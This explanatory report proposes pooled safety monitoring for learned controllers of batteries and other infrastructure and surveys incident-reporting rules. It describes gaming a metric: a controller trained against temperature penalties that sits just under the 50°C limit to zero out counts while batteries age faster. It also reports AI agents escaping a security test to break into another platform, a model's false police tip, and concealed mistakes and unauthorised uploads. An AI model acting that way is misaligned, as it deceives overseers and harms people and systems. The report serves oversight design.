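Updates can also make a system less safe. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests that analysts can assume few setbacks in safety while a fleet's area of operation stays the same, because companies that want to make a profit avoid making their cars more dangerous. Companies do have that incentive, but they can still introduce a fault by accident, and a monitoring programme exists partly to catch such faults. In California, a company must amend its permit before it adds a new type of road, adds a new area or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per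 hour, but a new software version is not among the listed changes.

Cumulative figures are slow to show the effect of a bad update. Waymo drove about 50 million of its 271 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. If its rate of injury crashes had doubled in those three months, its overall advantage over human drivers would have fallen only from 82 to about 79 per cent. Researchers can isolate the latest period by subtracting one release from the next, because Waymo (2025) links to past versions of its data and explains each change of method. The battery company should go further and calculate every rate separately for each version of the model.

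The company could also install the new version on a few sites first. For example, it could update a random 50 of 100 similar sites and run both groups for two weeks, which gives 700 site-days per group. If a cell gets too hot on 3 per cent of site-days under the old version and 6 per cent under the new one, the company should expect 21 events in the old group and 42 in the updated group. That difference is about 2.7 standard deviations, provided both groups have the same weather, so that its effects cancel out.

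Such a trial would record too few rare events to show whether the update had changed their frequency. Fifty sites would be active for a total of about 4,200 hours in two weeks. At one protective activation per 10,000 hours, the company should expect about 0.4 activations, and only about two even if the update made them five times as common. The company would have to rely on more frequent events, especially the model's out-of-range proposals, and on tests it can run before any battery receives the update.

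One such test is replay. The fleet records about 105 million five-minute decisions a year. Engineers can feed the inputs from those decisions to the old and new versions, list the cases in which the new version requests much more power, and examine those that occurred when a cell was already hot. Replay also gives them a fixed reference, avoiding a moving baseline that can make drift look normal. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a similar aim for monitoring cars in service, which should give an early indication when a system departs from the behaviour expected of the one that passed its safety assessment, including after an over-the-air update.

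Replay is exact for only one decision at a time. If the old version charged at 0.5 MW and the new one would have charged at 0.9 MW, the recorded temperatures no longer apply five minutes later. From then on, engineers need a simulation of the battery. They can test the simulation by giving it the actions the real battery took and comparing its temperatures with the recorded ones. If it is typically wrong by 3 degrees, they can't use it to show that a new version running 2 degrees hotter is safe.

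*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recommends explicit safety checks and conservative estimates of what would have happened under different settings, because the operators of a large supercomputer would be reluctant to trust an opaque optimiser. For the batteries, a conservative estimate could add the simulation's usual error to every predicted temperature before comparing it with the limit.

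### Where would the limits come from?

Airlines took many of their limits from manufacturers that had spent decades testing structures and investigating accidents. Boeing, for example, can say how hard a landing must be before the aircraft needs an inspection. Nobody has comparable experience with learned battery controllers to show how one behaves in the months before it causes a fire, or whether there is any warning.

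The equipment is much better understood than the controller. A cell overheats in the same way whether a person or a model set the power, so the supplier's temperature and voltage limits still apply. The company can start with those and treat its other limits as provisional, since a safety takeover, for example, may turn out to have little connection with damage.

It can also tie each count to a specific claim about why the system is safe. Engineers set out such claims in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each step. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes attaching safety performance indicators to these claims to check in operation whether the assumptions behind them hold. If the battery company's argument assumes that the safety layer predicts temperatures to within 2 degrees, the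 company should count how often the error exceeds 2 degrees. Frequent errors of that size would undermine the argument even if no battery had been damaged.

Indicators chosen this way can only test dangers that are already in the safety case, so the company would still need to look for unusual behaviour that no rule covers, as airlines do with anomaly detectors. It should also check whether the events it counts predict harm. It could measure harm by lost capacity, swollen cells and replaced modules, which are far more common than fires and which technicians can measure without knowing the event counts. Time above 50°C is worth counting if batteries that spend longer above it wear out faster than others of the same age in the same climate. If operator takeovers do not predict harm after several years, the company could stop treating them as a measure of risk, although they might still be useful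 for studying the control room.

### When training lowers the count but not the risk

Some pilots aim to stay just inside a limit when their airline punishes them for exceeding it. A learned controller can also come to operate just inside a limit if training rewards it for producing fewer events, and it may do so far more precisely than a pilot could.

Suppose the company subtracts points in training for every event above 50°C. Before the change, a typical battery spends five hours a day at 38°C and one hour at 52°C. Afterwards, the model holds it at 49.5°C for all six hours, which lets it trade more power, and the number of recorded exceedances falls to zero. As a rough rule, battery ageing doubles in speed for every 10 degrees of extra heat, so the battery now ages about 75 per cent faster during those six hours than it did before.

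Keeping the monitoring counts out of training is not quite enough. If engineers train 20 versions and install the one with the fewest events, they have still selected for a low count. Some of that version's lower count will be luck, and some may come from behaviour that the rule misses. The company should therefore keep a few measures out of both training and selection, and use them only to check the chosen version. These could include the minutes above 48°C, or a limit that auditors choose afterwards.

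Analysts should also look at the whole distribution of temperatures. In the example, a tall peak just below 50°C would immediately reveal what the controller was doing. Physical damage is an even better check, because a model can't improve a battery's remaining capacity by learning the software's threshold. But damage takes months to appear, and an update can change the controller's behaviour much sooner.

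Hard limits on a controller's actions may work better than penalties during training. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* describes a cooling controller that first imitated the existing control system and then had its unsafe actions corrected before they took effect. It had far fewer temperature violations than a method that relied on penalties, and still saved substantial power.

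However, training a model with the safety layer in place may not discourage it from proposing too much power, since the layer will always reduce the amount. A high rate of out-of-range proposals could then mean only that the model relies on the layer to limit power, which is harmless as long as the layer works. If the company penalises these proposals to lower the rate, the rate is no longer an independent measure. The company would do better not to penalise them, and instead to run the model in simulation with the layer switched off, or with its temperature readings a few degrees too low, to see how hot the cells would become.

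## Who could run a shared programme for operators of AI?

Airlines could pool their data in ASIAS because they trusted MITRE to hold it, agreed on common definitions and had legal protection from penalties. The FAA could also fix many of the problems they found. Each airline gained when its rivals flew more safely, since a crash anywhere makes people wary of flying. Companies that use AI to run batteries, cooling plants or cars meet some of these conditions. Grid companies have exchanged lessons from power failures for years. But most reporting rules that cover AI require reports only after something has gone badly wrong, and none of the main schemes combines routine data from different companies' learned controllers.

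### What companies have to report

In the table, a provider is the company that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models. NHTSA is the US road safety regulator, and NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets and enforces reliability rules for the grid.

| Scheme | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees it | Routine events? |
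|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Death or serious harm; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National authorities, then the European Commission | No |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Model's developer | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities | No |
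| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Critical operators in sectors such as energy and water | Significant disruption | 24 hours | National authorities | No |
| NHTSA crash order, 2025 version | Makers and operators of automated cars | Crash with the system on, or on shortly before | 5 days if serious; monthly if minor | NHTSA and the public, with some details withheld | Minor crashes, but no near misses |
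| NERC event analysis | Grid companies | Listed disturbances | First alert in about a day, analysis in weeks | NERC; anonymous lessons go to the public | No |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State emergency office | No |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State authorities | No |

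In a normal month, the invented fleet of 1,000 batteries has 900 events near a limit, 18 protective-device activations and 54 safety takeovers. None of these schemes would normally require a report on any of these events, even if all three numbers doubled.

If all 1,000 batteries instead disconnected at once while discharging at full power, the grid would lose 1,000 MW. That is twice the 500 MW threshold at which NERC's process covers a sudden drop in output from batteries, wind or solar plants. But NERC generally registers such plants only if they have about 20 MW or more at one connection point, so a company with a thousand one-megawatt sites might never have dealt with NERC. Grid operators would have to reconstruct the event from outside the company.

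The same event might not count in Europe. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* summarises draft guidance from 2025 under which a disruption is irreversible if, for example, the operator has to rebuild a substation or replace specialised equipment. A blackout that ended within a few hours would probably not qualify, unless it also killed someone or did serious harm. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that the Act's terms are vague or undefined.

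According to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation page, one aim of incident reporting is to detect risks early. If operators must report only after a death or a wrecked substation, their reports can give early warning only of later incidents.

NHTSA's order covers much smaller events, including crashes with little more than $1,000 of damage. But it doesn't collect the miles each fleet drove, so analysts need another source for those to calculate a rate.

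The nearest equivalent of a shared exceedance rate is NERC's count of relay errors. Relays disconnect a faulty line or machine. Every quarter, their owners report how often the relays operated, tripped wrongly or failed to trip. NERC divides the errors by the operations and tracks the rate from year to year. The count is compulsory, includes harmless errors and uses one definition for everyone, which shows that an industry can pool this kind of data. It does not record whether a learned model was controlling the equipment the relay protects.

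### Europe's monitoring duty

Article 72 of the AI Act also sets a duty that looks much more like flight data monitoring. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data throughout a system's lifetime, including data from the companies that use it, as the compliance guide Standard Intelligence explains. An operator with 50 battery sites could therefore expect its supplier to ask for operating records.

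But those records stay with the provider, and each provider chooses what to measure. The original Act would have let the Commission impose a standard template for the monitoring plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed that power to give providers more flexibility, and instead requires guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Two providers could both comply even if one counted cells above 50°C and the other counted only disconnections.

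The articles on monitoring and incident reporting have applied since 2 August 2026, but the 2026 regulation postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. A provider can hardly have duties for a high-risk system before then, so in practice the monitoring and reporting duties probably begin on the later dates.

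Older systems may stay exempt from the monitoring duty for much longer. If a provider has put one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A company could install one battery controller in November 2027 and 999 more in 2028 without taking on the duty. How much retraining counts as a significant change will matter a great deal for fleets that update their models often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not significantly changed.

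Some controllers may never be covered. Infrastructure software is high-risk only if it is a safety component. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new definition of a safety component excludes software used solely for performance, efficiency or convenience. Software whose failure would endanger people still qualifies. The battery company could argue that its model only trades electricity and that a separate device will disconnect an overheating battery. A regulator could reply that such devices sometimes fail and that battery fires are dangerous. The same argument would arise over data-centre cooling.

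Even when a system is covered, infrastructure incidents may be reported elsewhere. If a provider already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only incidents involving fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) notes that energy and water companies already report disruptions within 24 hours under the Resilience Directive. This limit avoids duplicate paperwork, but an authority that receives a report of a power failure may not learn which model was in control.

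### What AI laboratories tell each other

AI laboratories have more recent experience of sharing incidents, though most involved software agents rather than physical equipment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the source five days later. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for stronger requirements to share information.

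California officials said the attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that no such breakout had clearly met the definition used in the three state laws. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which considered the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

Commentators disagree on whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act's definition of a serious incident covers it, because the attack caused no death, serious damage or loss of critical infrastructure. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this attack was reportable but that future ones may not be. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where the EU was affected and what they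 have changed.

A short reporting deadline does little if nobody notices the event. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the incident in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Even if Anthropic had reported it immediately after detection, most of the delay would have remained. Routine monitoring addresses the delay between an event and its discovery.

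In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The agencies also define near misses and offer channels for reporting both.

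This is a much lower threshold than the state laws use, but it would still miss most of what a battery programme needs. The advice covers agents built on generative models, and mainly their training and testing, so it excludes a small network that sets charging power. The network also doesn't compromise a control when it sets the power too high and the safety layer reduces it, which happens 3,600 times a month in the invented fleet.

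AI laboratories in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also agreed in 2025 to exchange information privately about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. OpenAI has gone further by publishing six preliminary accounts of misbehaviour observed over six months, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI将向美国政府提议设立AI安全报告机制*. They range from concealed mistakes to files uploaded without the user's permission. The accounts could help another laboratory recognise a problem, but they are too few to show whether it is becoming more common. OpenAI also plans to propose a federal reporting mechanism.

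### Proposals to report like aviation

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give AI something closer to aviation's written reports. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) recommends four measures that aviation has in some form. Developers would report near misses, including those during training and internal use, and outsiders would investigate the most serious cases. The paper also calls for trials of "safe harbor" arrangements, which would protect companies that report early and candidly, and for checks that the promised fixes take place.

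Who receives the reports is a separate choice. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and compares systems run by regulators with those run by other agencies. American pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A similar system would let control-room staff admit to ignoring an alarm without writing to the body that licenses their employer.

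Other proposals rely on people outside the companies to report flaws. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls for a standard report form, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to every company affected. At present, a researcher may tell only one developer about a flaw that several share. Infrastructure operators that share a model would have the same problem if one found a fault and told only the supplier.

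Matias and Zhang (2026) object in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that rules aimed at large developers leave out openly available models and the agents people build from them. A battery company, for example, could train its controller from an open model, with no supplier monitoring the fleet. Matias and Zhang want reporting that is independent of the developers.

Hoefer warns that a candid report of what failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another developer. Other critics don't trust companies' own accounts, and the signatories of an open letter described by Uuk want the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare. Volume is also a problem. The warnings about helicopters at Washington were easy to overlook among thousands of other reports, so adding reports of near misses will help only if someone can sort them.

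None of these proposals would create a pool of routine operating data. GovAI's comes closest, since it would have regulators specify which data developers must preserve, but investigators would use that data after an event. ASIAS uses both operating data and reports. If operators filed ten reports of overheated batteries in May and twenty in June, the reports alone would not show whether the batteries were running hotter or working longer hours, or whether staff were reporting more conscientiously. Operating data would show which, while the reports might explain why an operator hesitated to switch the model off.

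### What would stop operators from sharing?

Liability is probably the most serious obstacle. A log showing that a company's batteries came near their limits 900 times a month would be powerful evidence against it after a fire. European law gives companies reasons both to report and to hold back. A company that fails to report a serious incident risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, according to Latham & Watkins, and may also face civil claims. For general-purpose models, the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the report still puts the facts on record.

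A workable compromise would protect the copy of its logs that a company sends to the pool but leave the originals available to courts. An injured person would be no worse off than without the pool. The FAA followed similar reasoning when it refused to protect any other data that airlines mixed in with their flight recordings. Protection should also lapse if a company learns of a hazard through the pool and does nothing.

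Immunity is useful only to companies that would otherwise face a penalty. Fischer and Presta note that US computer-crime law requires intent, so companies have mostly not been held responsible when their agents broke into other systems. Infrastructure operators can face ordinary legal claims for fires and blackouts, so they might value protection more than the laboratories do.

Sharing safety counts would expose fewer trade secrets than companies may claim, since a rival learns little about a model from the number of hot cells per 10,000 hours. Minute-by-minute charging power is more sensitive, because it would reveal how a company trades, and competitors in the same electricity market could use it to coordinate their bids. The pool doesn't need that data, because each site could calculate its own counts from a shared definition and send only those, keeping the full record for an investigation.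 ASIAS began in much the same way, with the data on the airlines' own servers.

Suppliers are harder to keep anonymous when there are only a few. If two suppliers each have half the market and the pooled rate is 50 events per 10,000 hours, a supplier with a rate of 40 can work out that its rival's is 60. With ten equal suppliers, it would learn only that the other nine average about 51. The programme could instead name the suppliers. Pilots need anonymity because they could lose their jobs if named, but that reason doesn't apply to model versions, and operators choosing between models would benefit from a fair comparison. Named suppliers would have a stronger motive to keep their event counts low, so someone else would have to define the events and check the logs.

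Infrastructure data also carry a security risk that flight data mostly do not. A list of sites that overheat, or of the conditions that make every battery disconnect, would help an attacker. Coarse national rates reveal little, and whoever holds the data could keep locations separate from events, as ASIAS separates crews from flights. A fault common to every site is harder to keep secret, because many operators need the warning and one of them may leak it. Software companies usually distribute a fix before they publish the details of a fault, which would work here too if the supplier could update the sites quickly.

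Companies that run AI have an easier task than airlines in one respect. Pilots may object to being recorded or hide mistakes to protect their pay, so airlines have to strike a bargain with their unions, but recording a model requires no such bargain. People still run the sites, though. Staff choose what reason to enter when they take over from a model, and technicians decide whether to mention a bypassed sensor. If managers punish them for what they report, the programme will lose information that software can't record. Without a union, nobody has an obvious interest in objecting when a company misuses the data.

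Rival companies benefit to some extent from each other's safety. A large battery fire could bring stricter rules and higher insurance premiums for the whole industry, and California's freeway ban on Waymo has probably made people more wary of other robotaxis. Companies also use the same weather services and cell types and face the same grid faults, so one operator's trouble can be an early warning for others. A defect found only in one model is less relevant to a company that uses another, and the supplier may prefer that customers not hear about it. Voluntary sharing will therefore work best for common hazards, and companies will probably need a legal duty to report defects in particular models.

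### Supplier, operator or regulator?

The model's supplier can see a fault soonest. If 20 companies each run 50 of the 1,000 batteries, a typical company has about 9,000 active hours a month and should expect 0.9 protective-device activations in that time. If the rate doubled, the supplier would see the monthly total rise from 18 to 36, an increase of more than four standard deviations if the sites fail independently. A single company's expected count would rise only to 1.8, and it would need 20 months of data to see the change as clearly.

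The supplier has an interest in defending its product and has data only from that product. It can't tell whether a rise in hot cells comes from its model or from a heatwave that is also affecting competitors' batteries, and it may never hear that a technician replaced a swollen cell. The site operator knows about the replaced cell, the maintenance and the staff, and usually pays for any damage. The operator should keep the complete record so that the evidence survives if the supplier goes out of business or the operator changes supplier.

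A regulator can compel companies to contribute and can order a correction, but its reach varies widely by industry. NHTSA can press for a recall and NERC can write a new standard, while data-centre cooling often has no safety regulator. In Europe, national authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of a serious incident report. They keep responsibility for critical infrastructure even when the system uses a general-purpose model that the AI Office would otherwise supervise. One model running in ten countries could therefore have ten supervisors, each seeing only the events in its own country.

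A regulator that holds all the data also has drawbacks. Companies will send less if the same office sets their fines, and the regulator may not act on what it receives. The FAA had plenty of data about helicopters at Washington and did not act on it. NERC runs a centre where electricity companies share information about security threats, and keeps it separate from its enforcement staff. A similar unit could hold battery data, with outside auditors checking both the companies' counts and the regulator's response.

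Where no regulator exists, an insurer could run part of the programme, since it covers many companies and can require them to share data as a condition of the policy. It would have to promise not to raise a customer's premium because of the data that customer shared, and operators might not believe the promise. A non-profit that held the data and was paid by several insurers and operators would be easier to trust.

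Organising such pools by industry makes more sense than building one for all AI. Two battery operators with different AI models have the same cells, limits and causes of fire, while a battery operator and a robotaxi company have no event in common except perhaps a human takeover. Each site would send its standard counts, hours and model version to the industry's independent holder. The supplier would receive the detailed records for its own model, and the regulator would receive rates and reports of serious incidents, with the right to demand more.

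The supplier needs its data within hours, because a bad update can reach every site overnight. The independent holder can work more slowly, perhaps monthly, since its main tasks are to compare suppliers, find hazards they share and check that a correction has lasted. Even a monthly schedule would be quicker than ASIAS was for PSA Airlines.
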